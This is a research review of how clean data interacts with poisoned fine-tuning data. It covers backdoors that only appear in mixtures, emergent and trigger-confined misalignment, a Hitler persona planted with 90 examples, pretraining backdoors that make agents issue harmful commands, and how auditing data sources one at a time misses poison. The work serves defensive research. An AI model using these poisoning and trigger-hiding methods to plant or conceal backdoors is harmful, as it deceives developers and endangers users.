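The formula does not account for batches, so it cannot explain why 500 poisoned lists stopped working when Clarke and colleagues added more clean ones. It also leaves out the optimiser. In their German experiment with Gemma, students trained with Adam learned the backdoor, while students trained with plain SGD never answered in German at any of three learning rates. The SGD students may simply have trained too little.

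The formula also doesn't explain how much Alpaca's own answers weakened the trait. With 10,000 poisoned examples, replacing 10,000 of the 20,000 clean lists with unrelated data should lower L only from 0.82 to 0.77, but the rate of German answers fell from 33.6% to 10.4%. Clarke and colleagues treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

### Small models and low-rank adapters

In their post *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) say their evidence comes from "small models fine-tuned on datasets we constructed". The two language models have 8 and 4 billion parameters. Nobody has tested whether the effect occurs in pretraining or in full fine-tuning of larger models.

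Apart from the digit classifier, nearly all the experiments trained low-rank adapters and left the original weights fixed. When Clarke and colleagues trained all of Gemma's weights, all nine students learned to answer the trigger name in German, but six later lost the behaviour completely. None of the nine comparable students with adapters lost it completely. The two groups were trained at different learning rates, so full fine-tuning may not be the cause of the loss.

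The effect also seems to occur only when the poisoned examples are weak on their own. When the poison was openly risky financial advice, for example, students became misaligned without any clean data. Souly and colleagues saw no comparable strengthening in their fine-tuning experiments on harmful requests. Their poisoned examples showed the behaviour openly, and every training set already included as many refusals without the trigger as poisoned examples, so the contrast was present before they added more clean data.

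### Auditing data sets one at a time

The most thorough way for a developer to check a data source before combining it with others is to train a model on that source alone and test it. The 5,000 poisoned lists would pass this check even if the developer knew the trigger, because a student trained on them alone never answers in German. The 100,000 clean lists would also pass, since the backdoor appears only in a model trained on both.

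Removing one source at a time from the full mixture doesn't show which source is responsible for the backdoor either, because the backdoor disappears whether the developer removes the poisoned lists or the clean ones.

Several recent methods use a model's training data to predict what it will learn. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, had a language model rate how strongly a data set pushes towards misbehaviour. They combined the ratings with how often each kind of failure occurs and how prone the target model already is to it. The resulting forecasts ranked a randomly chosen case of misalignment above a randomly chosen harmless one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When leading language models made the forecast directly, they scored 48% to 65%.

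Some of the data sets were mixtures, with 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples showing a failure and the rest taken from ordinary fine-tuning data. The method can therefore assess a finished mixture, but a forecast for one component can't account for data that a developer adds later. The failure scores came from 200 multiple-choice questions for each type of failure, so a backdoor would not affect the score unless the questions contained its trigger.

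*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a similar test, in which a model reads one data set and chooses which of eight behaviours training on it would produce. For the German teacher's 5,000 lists, the correct answer is "no visible change" when training on them alone, but "German after a certain name" when training on the mixture.

Comparing data sets might reveal more than checking each one separately. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes consensus decoding, a method for when a developer has several data sets for the same task and a minority carry a trait. Consensus decoding keeps the trait out of the model's answers but does not prevent a student from learning it from any one data set.

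A more direct check would be to train on the suspect data together with clean answers to similar requests. This would have exposed the backdoor in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, provided the test prompts included the trigger. A developer using inoculation prompting wrote the instruction and can include it when testing the model, but if the trigger is unknown, the developer would have to guess which feature distinguishes the poisoned prompts.

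A trigger can arise without an attacker. Some developers train one student on the outputs of several specialised teachers. If only the teacher for medical questions has an unwanted trait, medical prompts could act as the trigger, and the other teachers' answers would supply the clean data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as a distinctive template or a tag with the teacher's name, before mixing data. They have not tested this, and it would not help when the trigger is the subject of the prompts, because a developer can't remove the subject without changing the questions themselves.

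## Does benign data remove misalignment or confine it to certain prompts?

Benign data often confines misalignment to certain prompts instead of removing it. In several experiments, adding benign examples reduced misbehaviour on ordinary prompts to nearly zero, but the models still misbehaved when prompts resembled the poisoned examples. Testing only on ordinary prompts therefore can't show whether the misalignment was removed or confined.

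### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that a model develops after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) first reported it in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, and the model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

Unlike a hidden signal, the security holes in this data are visible to a competent programmer. Researchers therefore know which prompts resemble the poisoned examples and can use those prompts to test for a trait that clean data has not removed.

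In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many separate features. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones, and that training on insecure code strengthens a malicious character, along with its other behaviour, because such a character would write that code.

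### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also varied the share of bad answers in sets of 6,000 examples, filling the rest with correct answers on the same subject. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. With code, it appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure, and it was still mild. Because the total was fixed, these thresholds also correspond to counts of 1,500 and 4,500 bad examples.

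The bad data had an effect even when the misalignment score was still 0%: with only 5% bad examples, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active.

Other studies report different thresholds. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. They report noticeable misalignment in finance, health and law only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong, and none from any mixture of correct and incorrect code. However, their paper contradicts itself, since one passage calls the effect of 10% to 25% incorrect data insignificant and another reports a tenfold rise in dangerous answers.

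Models seem to become dishonest with much less bad data. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed bad medical advice into ordinary instruction data and tested whether models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. A mixture with 1% bad data lowered the honesty score by 25% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 8% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the same models before this training.

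On a separate test of deception, the researchers put the threshold at about 2% bad data for Qwen and 30% for Llama. The Llama figure is doubtful because its deception rate was 30.6% with 30% bad data but only 26.7% with 50%, compared with 25.7% when trained on clean data alone.

The thresholds therefore depend on the model, the subject and the test, and none of these experiments separates the share of bad examples from their count. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) comes closer because it removes bad examples without replacing them. In its results, which examples remained mattered more than a modest fall in their number. Randomly removing 20% of them barely changed a misalignment rate of 45%. Removing the 20% with the greatest estimated influence lowered the rate to 40%, and removing the 20% with the least raised it to almost 55%.

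### Adding 5% clean data

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested clean data as a defence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 poisoned examples from one of four subjects and added 5% as many clean instruction examples throughout the training set. This lowered the poisoned share only from 100% to about 95%.

They chose the extra examples either at random or by comparing models. In the second method, they excluded refusals and preferred examples that misaligned models predicted much worse than an aligned model did. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions about the training subject.

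| Training subject | General: no clean data | General: random | General: selected | Same subject: no clean data | Same subject: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| Law | 25.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 16.8% | 18.2% |

About 270 selected examples removed more than 90% of the general misalignment and almost none of the misbehaviour on the training subject. Kaczér and colleagues count the second result as a success because they want companies that offer fine-tuning to let customers teach a model unusual behaviour without making it harmful everywhere.

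Each figure comes from a single run. Some of the apparent improvement with random examples may also be due to incoherence, because only coherent answers could count as misaligned. In the security experiment, random clean data raised the rate of incoherent answers from 19% to 26%. The selected examples lowered it to 15%, so incoherence can't explain their effect.

The model learned to answer medical questions with bad advice directly from the poisoned examples. Whether a prompt that merely resembles those examples can bring back the broad misbehaviour is a separate question.

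### Conditional misalignment

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that benign data can confine misalignment to certain prompts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed in different proportions with ordinary chat requests answered by GPT-4.1. They then asked the models eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without a system prompt telling them to put their answers in a code template.

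| Model | Insecure share | Misaligned, ordinary prompt | Misaligned, code template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained under the template even when only 5% of the examples were insecure. Other prompts that suggested coding also raised the rate, although a note that the user was a Python programmer raised it less than the templates did. The pattern recurred in DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from another company, and with bad security advice in place of insecure code.

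The local share, meaning the fraction of poisoned examples among those that resemble the test prompt, helps explain the results in the table. The chat examples contain no coding tasks, so nearly all the coding examples are insecure however much chat data is added. Chat data can therefore correct the model's behaviour in conversation while leaving it largely unchanged in coding contexts. In GPT-4o, cutting the share of insecure examples from 90% to 20% hardly changed the misalignment rate under the template.

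This may also be why 10% chat data kept GPT-4o aligned on ordinary prompts, while 25% secure code did not in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Only the chat examples resembled the test questions. Secure code might do more to remove the fault in coding contexts, since it directly contradicts the insecure examples, but Wang and colleagues tested their mixtures on general questions.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues made the clean and poisoned examples much more alike. All were recipes, and only the fish and seafood ones contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the researchers reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time on one question, 4.3% on another and 1.4% on a third. With 100 answers sampled per question, the 1.4% rate probably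 reflects only one or two answers.

The appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several ordinary prompts when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous, although the main text reports no misalignment on ordinary prompts at any share of poisonous recipes.

In both experiments, some feature always separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Adding safe fish recipes would probably have done more to remove the fault, but a developer would need to know where the fault was before writing them.

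### A persona from 90 examples

Harmless-looking examples can produce the same pattern. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 90 personal questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each question contained an unusual formatting instruction. The other 3,000 examples were ordinary requests with the model's own answers, so poisoned examples made up 2.9% of the data.

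The resulting model normally identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well. When Dubiński and colleagues tested such models with the formatting instruction, the models said their name was Hitler 31% of the time when asked, and 11% of their answers to the general questions were misaligned. Clarke and colleagues note that training on the 90 examples alone produced the persona even without the trigger. The clean examples therefore confined the persona to prompts with the trigger.

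Training can confine misalignment to certain prompts even without benign data. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three open models only on bad medical advice, with a formatting trigger in every example. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with the trigger and 0% to 1% of the time without it. Adding benign medical data changed these ranges very little.

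Saxena concludes that the trigger alone creates the boundary, but the study's results on risky financial advice are weaker. Without clean data, 6% to 16% of answers were misaligned even when the trigger was absent. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and investment are too common in general knowledge for a model to separate them cleanly from everything else.

### Financial advice with and without a trigger

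To test the effect of clean data, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same kind of financial advice, with or without general instruction data. In some runs, every poisoned example had a distinctive system prompt, either an unrelated tag or an instruction to be malicious. The table gives the range of misaligned answer rates across runs. The original model's rate was 4.8%.

| Poisoned examples | Trigger | Clean examples | With trigger | Without trigger |
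|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | None | None | – | 19.0–25.0% |
| 1,500 | None | 30,000 | – | 3.4–6.4% |
| 1,500 | Malicious instruction | 30,000 | 49.4–54.2% | 3.3–5.4% |
| 6,000 | Unrelated tag | 30,000 | 38.7–43.5% | at most 3.6% |

On prompts without a trigger, all the diluted models look as good as the original. With the trigger, two of the three groups are still badly misaligned. The clean data was general instruction data, so it did not have to resemble the poisoned examples closely to have this effect. That differs from the experiments in which poison had no effect until clean data was added.

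Even the diluted runs without a trigger don't prove that benign data removed the misalignment. The test conditions differed only in their system prompts, but the subject of finance could itself act as a trigger. A student model that behaves well on general questions might still give reckless answers about money.

In separate runs without clean data, the malicious instruction only partly confined misalignment to prompts that included it. Students gave misaligned answers 53.4% of the time with the instruction and 11.3% without it, which is within Saxena's range for finance. At a higher learning rate, the instruction gave no clear protection. For this kind of data, a trigger can partly confine misalignment to prompts that contain it, and adding clean data confines it much more.

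### A test that separates removal from confinement

An overall misalignment rate is an average over prompts. If a fraction f of the test prompts contain the trigger, and the model misbehaves at rate c on those and rate u on the rest, the overall rate is

f·c + (1−f)·u.

In a standard test, f is usually zero or close to it, so the test measures u and gives almost no information about c. For example, GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of prompts that asked for a code template (c) and 0.4% of prompts that didn't (u). If 1% of the test prompts ask for a code template (f), the overall rate is still only 0.6%.

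To separate removal from confinement, researchers need to measure the rate at several degrees of resemblance to the poisoned data:

1. Train models on the poisoned examples alone, on the mixture and on the clean examples alone, with several random seeds for each.
2. Ask all the models the same questions in several versions, from ordinary wording to a close imitation of the poisoned examples' subject and format.
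3. Compare the models separately on each version, using those trained on clean examples as the baseline.

If the benign data removed the misalignment, a model trained on the mixture should give misaligned answers at the baseline rate on every version of the questions. If the benign data confined the misalignment, the rate should match the baseline on ordinary wording and rise as the questions become more like the poisoned examples. A rate that is lower on every version than it would be without the benign data, but still rises, would indicate partial removal and partial confinement.

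*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a suitable range of 18 system prompts, from an empty one, through neutral roles such as doctor or accountant, to requests for risky advice or insecure code.

The baseline matters because fine-tuning on harmless data can also produce answers that count as misaligned. *Position* (2026) reports rates of 5.9% after training on unusual aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. A remaining rate of 5% might therefore come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the poisoned data.

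The test is hardest to run when developers don't know which examples are poisoned. They could wrap standard questions in the format of each data source, but triggers can be hard to guess. For example, Dubiński and colleagues included an instruction to adopt unexpected characters in the persona's training data. In some models, an instruction never to adopt such characters later brought the persona out. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers two tools that could narrow the search. One looks for unintended behaviour in a finished model, and the other traces that behaviour to particular parts of the training data.

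The same doubt applies to hidden signals. Draganov and colleagues measured their Catholicism trait by asking the student about its favourites. If clean data lowers that score, the preference may be gone, or it may survive on prompts that resemble the teacher's examples. A dilution test for the owl preference should therefore also ask about animals within a request for numbers.

### Why confinement can still be a gain

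Misalignment that appears only on prompts with a trigger does less harm than general misalignment if most prompts lack the trigger. Suppose clean data cuts misalignment on ordinary prompts from 20% to 0.4% but leaves it at 22.3% on prompts with the trigger. If 1% of users' prompts contain the trigger, the overall rate falls from 20% to 0.6%. If 30% do, it falls from about 21% to 7%. Dubiński and colleagues argue similarly for the methods they tested, which often eliminated misalignment on ordinary prompts and also reduced it on prompts with the trigger.

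A known fault is also easier to manage when it is confined to certain prompts. A company that knows its model is unreliable only in coding contexts can monitor those contexts or keep the model out of them.

Confining misalignment to a trigger helps less when the trigger is common, as code templates are for a programming assistant. It may not help at all if an attacker knows the trigger, because the attacker can use it at will and the average over ordinary users no longer describes the risk. Confinement also makes unknown misalignment harder to detect, because the model is more likely to pass its safety tests.

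## Does it matter whether the added text is human-written and when it is trained on?

Whether a human wrote the added text probably matters less than how closely it resembles the poisoned examples and when the student trains on it. In one set of experiments, 100,000 harmless examples barely weakened a backdoor when mixed with the poisoned examples but nearly erased it when the model trained on them afterwards.

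### Human-written and clean are different properties

Pretraining studies mostly use human-written text as their clean data, while studies of hidden traits mostly use the output of an unaffected model.

| Experiment | Clean examples | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia pretraining | The Pile, a public text collection | Mostly people |
| Hu and colleagues, command-line agents | FineWeb, a corpus of web pages | Mostly people |
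| Souly and colleagues, Llama fine-tuning | Refusals of harmful requests | The original Llama model |
| Clarke and colleagues, German teacher | Number lists | The original student model |
| Clarke and colleagues, bird names | Names still in use | Audubon, in 1838 |
| Prasanna and colleagues, animal preferences | Chat and mathematics answers | The original student model |

Mixing data from several teachers with unrelated biases might also weaken each bias, but Prasanna and colleagues decided against this because a developer is unlikely to have several teachers of the same ability.

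The bird experiment shows that human authorship alone doesn't determine the outcome. People wrote both Audubon's bird names and Dolly's general instructions, but the names strengthened the 19th-century persona, while the persona hardly appeared with Dolly.

One advantage of human-written text is that it shouldn't contain the teacher's hidden signal, because a person shares no weights with the teacher. It can still show the trait openly, as an article praising owls would.

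It is also hard to know who wrote a text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, point out that crowd workers sometimes use ChatGPT for writing that developers pay them to do. Text that a person drafted and a model reworded isn't reliably free of hidden signals either. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* found that a preference can pass through paraphrases of sentences the teacher model did not write.

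An unaffected model's output has a different advantage when the student starts as that same model. The student already predicts this text about as well as possible, so training on it mainly moves the student back towards its starting point. Training on human-written text also teaches the student new facts and a new style, so the two could dilute a trait differently even if they covered the same requests.

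### The missing experiment

The most direct test would add growing amounts of ordinary human-written text to a fixed set of examples with a hidden trait. No experiment described so far does this for a trait learned from a teacher. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists whether such traits survive mixing as an open question.

A good version would start with, say, 10,000 number lists from an owl-loving teacher and add 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 clean examples of one of three kinds:

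- ordinary requests with answers by people
- the same requests with answers by the original model
- number lists by the original model

Comparing the first two kinds would show the effect of authorship, and comparing the last two would show the effect of resemblance to the poisoned lists. Until someone runs this test, the best evidence about hidden signals in human-written text comes from watermarks.

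### Watermarks in mixtures with human text

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output to make it identifiable. In the version that Sander and colleagues mainly used, a secret key and the two preceding tokens determine which quarter of the vocabulary is "green", and the model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice this, but someone with the key can count the green tokens.

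Sander and colleagues call a watermark radioactive if a student model trained on watermarked text picks up a detectable trace of the watermark. Their teacher, Llama-2-chat-7B, wrote 100,000 instructions with answers, and their student was Llama-1-7B. They varied the watermarked share of the training data from 0% to 100% and filled the rest with unwatermarked text from the same teacher.

Detection depended on the share of watermarked text in the training data and on what the tester had access to. With the student's weights and the watermarked training text, a tester could detect a 1% share with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if the student had never trained on watermarked text. With the weights but not the exact text, a 5% share gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵. A tester who could only read the student's answers and didn't have the training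 text needed a share of about 10%. The size of the training set was fixed, so a smaller share also meant fewer watermarked examples.

The researchers also replaced the unwatermarked filler with human-written conversations from Open Assistant, a public dataset. When 10% of the data was watermarked, the trace was stronger with human-written filler than with model-written filler.

P-values are a poor measure of the trace's size because they also depend on how many tokens the tester scores. The last column below therefore converts them to the approximate excess over 25%, the rate at which a student without the watermark should predict green tokens. The conversion uses a standard error of about √(0.25 × 0.75/N) for N tokens and assumes that the tests on mixtures scored 225,000 tokens, as in the main experiment.

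| Student's training data | Tokens scored | log₁₀ of p-value | Excess green predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked text only | 10,000 | −32.4 | 5.2 points |
| 10% watermarked, 90% human-written | 225,000 | −32 | 1.1 points |
| 10% watermarked, 90% model-written | 225,000 | −15 | 0.7 points |
| The previous mixture, then human-written text | 225,000 | −8 | 0.5 points |

Diluting the poisoned text to 10% of the training data left about 14% of the watermark's effect with model-written filler and 21% with human-written filler, so human-written filler protected somewhat less. Both figures are close to the 10% that the linear model of training predicts when clean text is as sensitive to the signal as the poisoned text.

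Sander and colleagues suspect that the human-written text shared fewer three-token sequences with the watermarked text. If so, fewer of its examples contradicted the watermark, and what mattered was how closely the added text resembled the watermarked text, not who wrote it. The two added texts also differed in subject and format, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of who wrote them.

A watermark is an imperfect stand-in for a hidden trait. The watermark passed between models with different pretraining, whereas the owl preference usually needs a shared starting model. It was also much weaker in a student trained through a small adapter than in one whose weights could all change, the reverse of what Feng and colleagues found for the cat preference. By scoring enough tokens, a tester can also detect an excess too small to notice in a conversation, such as half a percentage point in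 token choice, so detecting a watermark doesn't mean that a hidden trait would be noticeable.

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) likewise lists the watermarked share of all training tokens, the model's size and the fine-tuning method among the main influences on how detectable a watermark is. It adds that detection is easier when the model fits the watermarked text more closely.

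### Model collapse is a different problem

Researchers who study model collapse also examine whether human-written data can protect a model from synthetic data. Model collapse is a decline in quality and variety that occurs when each generation of models trains on the output of earlier ones.

Studies disagree on how much protection human-written data gives. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models collapse when each generation's synthetic data replaces the earlier data, but not when it is added to the original human data and earlier synthetic data. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) proved for a regression problem that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving the model.

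Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as errors that keep growing over the generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues define it as errors that stop shrinking as data is added. A model whose error settles at a level that extra data can't lower has collapsed only under the second definition. In robust statistics, error has the same kind of limit when the share of contaminated data stays fixed.

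We can't tell from either result whether human-written data removes an inherited trait, because loss of variety has a different cause. If a model uses a phrase in one text out of 10,000, a sample of 10,000 of its texts will lack the phrase 37% of the time, and a student trained only on that sample may never produce it. If the developer keeps one human-written text containing the phrase in every generation's training set, the phrase can't disappear from the data.

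Human-written text can preserve rare phrases that synthetic data lacks, but it may do nothing to contradict a trait the model has inherited, such as a preference for owls. A developer could therefore restore the variety of a model's writing and leave its hidden trait intact.

### A trait over ten generations

Vo and colleagues studied what happens to a trait when each student model becomes the next teacher. They used 90 examples that named the owl to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls. This teacher wrote 30,000 number lists, and a filter removed every reply containing words. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, and that copy wrote lists for the next one. They ran three of these chains for ten generations each.

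When asked to choose an animal, the original teachers named the owl in every answer. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth-generation students in 21.1%. The unmodified model never named the owl in 300 answers.

This decay occurred without any clean data, so dilution didn't cause it. The trait weakened most at the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. It then faded slowly, and ten generations were too few to show whether it would vanish.

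The three chains aren't a random sample. Vo and colleagues chose two of the teachers partly because most of their lists passed the filter. Another teacher, trained the same way, wrote so much text that only 444 of its 30,000 replies passed the filter, and its student didn't pick up the trait.

To test whether the small number of lists could explain that failure, the researchers trained students on smaller samples of a successful teacher's lists. On the same test questions, students named the owl 53.3% of the time after training on about 19,700 lists, 15.0% after 4,467 and 1.7% after 1,857. The share was 100% in every case, so the number of distinct examples mattered. It wasn't the only influence, though, because 4,467 lists from another teacher produced a rate of only 1.7%.

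The students had also inherited more than their behaviour showed. Vo and colleagues measured how far each student's activations had shifted in the direction that owl training shifted the teachers' activations. In the tenth generation, the shift at one layer was still 57.5% as large as the teachers', although the owl appeared in only 21.1% of answers.

The default system prompt had been present throughout training. When the researchers removed it, the tenth-generation students never named the owl, but part of the shift in their activations remained. Adding a student's shift to the original model made that model name the owl in 18.9% of answers, even without the system prompt. The trait had become confined to the context used in training, much as misalignment did in the experiments with benign data.

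Mixing clean data into every generation should make a trait fade much faster. In the linear model, each student trained on a mixture keeps the same fraction of its teacher's trait. If half of each generation's data is clean number lists, that fraction is one half, and 0.1% of the trait is left after ten generations. If that half is instead text a hundredth as sensitive to the trait, each student keeps 99%, and 91% is left. These figures ignore the decay that Vo and colleagues observed without clean data, and they assume that every student trains to convergence.

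### Poison first, last or spread out

Training order changes the outcome even when the count and share stay the same. In the linear model, this is because clean steps can undo what the student learned from the poison only if they come after it.

The table applies this to the earlier example of 5,000 poisoned and 45,000 clean examples of the same kind, in batches of 32. It shows the fraction of the trait the student ends up with in directions it learns at different speeds.

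| Position of the poisoned examples | Fast (ηλ = 0.1) | Slower (ηλ = 0.001) | Slowest (ηλ = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | almost 0% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| Spread out | 10% | 7.9% | 1.4% |
| Last | 100% | 15% | 1.6% |

Order matters most in the fast column because the student forgets as quickly as it learns. Order matters less if the clean text is unrelated. When the clean text is a hundredth as sensitive to the trait, a student trained on the poison first keeps about 24% of the trait in the fast column instead of almost none.

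Souly and colleagues tested the three orders while fine-tuning Llama to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. They moved the poisoned examples and the matching refusals together, so the harmless instructions came before them, after them or in between.

Poisoned examples were most effective when spread throughout training. Putting them at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100 of them. Those placed at the beginning were mostly ineffective by the end of training. The linear model correctly predicts that early poison is weak, but it wrongly predicts that poison at the end is more effective than poison spread throughout.

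With only 20 poisoned examples, some of the backdoor survived when they came first in fine-tuning, but none formed when they came last. Souly and colleagues infer that the harmless fine-tuning made the backdoor harder to learn but did not completely remove an existing one. Consistent with this, when the poison came last, it took fewer poisoned examples to create the backdoor after 1,000 harmless examples than after 10,000. They had no good explanation for this pattern. In their Pythia runs, by contrast, more clean pretraining before the poison gave no visible protection.

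The learning rate also matters. Developers often lower it during training, which makes the last updates to the model small. When Souly and colleagues lowered it steadily, poisoned examples at the end of training became ineffective too.

### Clean training after the poison

Continuing to train on harmless data can remove a backdoor, but may take a lot of it. In the Llama experiments, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero after about 100,000 harmless examples. A similar number had little effect when mixed in with the poisoned data, probably because new poisoned examples kept restoring the backdoor.

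Backdoors planted during pretraining faded more slowly. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, then finished the normal schedule on clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 would lower it only about as much as going from 10 to 100.

The clean steps also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. This soon stopped, but the real trigger still worked. A developer testing for odd behaviour would then have been less likely to notice the backdoor.

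Watermarks fade slowly as well. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student a second time, on human-written text alone, about 70% of the excess in green predictions remained, by the conversion above. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) reports a larger test, in which a student trained on a watermarked version of Alpaca and then on 2.94 million unmarked examples. The p-value for the watermark rose from 2.2 × 10⁻⁹⁴ to 2.6 × 10⁻³⁶, so the signal was weaker but still unmistakable.

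How long a signal lasts also depends on what it changes. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), student models acquired deliberate marks from an AI evaluator's labels. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened marks in the surface form of answers but didn't erase them. A mark in how the student solved problems was essentially unchanged after 1,024 steps. Training designed to remove the marks did so much more effectively than continued ordinary training.

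### A few directly opposing examples

Examples that directly oppose a behaviour can weaken it with far less data. Souly and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, using 90 or 180 poisoned examples among 10,000. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples weakened the backdoor substantially, and 100 brought the attack success rate below 30%, though not to zero.

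Training a poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 opposing examples also reduced the attack success rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been trained on 52,000 general instructions.

The opposing examples worked without including the trigger. They taught the models to avoid answering even German questions in German, and this carried over to prompts with the trigger. A developer who uses this method therefore needs to know which behaviour to oppose, but doesn't need to know what triggers it. That is realistic for obedience to harmful requests, which developers already train models to refuse, but much less so for a hidden preference that nobody suspects.

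The method can also remove behaviour that users want. A model that answers every German question in English is of little use to German speakers. Souly and colleagues chose the language switch as a stand-in for harmful behaviour. With actual harmful behaviour, a broad refusal would usually do less damage.

### Backdoors that survive later training stages

Later training stages don't reliably remove a backdoor planted in pretraining. The three clean stages in Hu and colleagues' experiments were supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The first two included examples meant to make the model safer.

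The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts, after pretraining on data that was 0.1% poisoned documents.

| Stage completed | Stronger trigger | Weaker trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Right after pretraining, the success rate was low because the model hadn't learned the chat format used in the test. The first clean stage taught it that format, and the backdoor then appeared. A test before fine-tuning would have missed most of the risk. The poisoned models never issued the harmful command on ordinary command-line requests without a trigger.

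Later training removed the backdoor from Souly and colleagues' Pythia model, but that training directly opposed the German answers. Hu and colleagues' later stages taught general skills and safe conversation, which did little to counter the harmful command. The studies also differ in model, behaviour and amount of poison, so how directly the later training opposed the backdoor may not fully explain the difference in results.

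The relevance, volume and order of the added text can each change the result, and none of these experiments varies all three for the same trait. Normally, a model trains on most of its human-written text during pretraining, before it trains on a teacher's examples. That text can't undo a trait the model hasn't yet learned, so protection would have to come from text that the developer mixes with the teacher's examples or adds afterwards.
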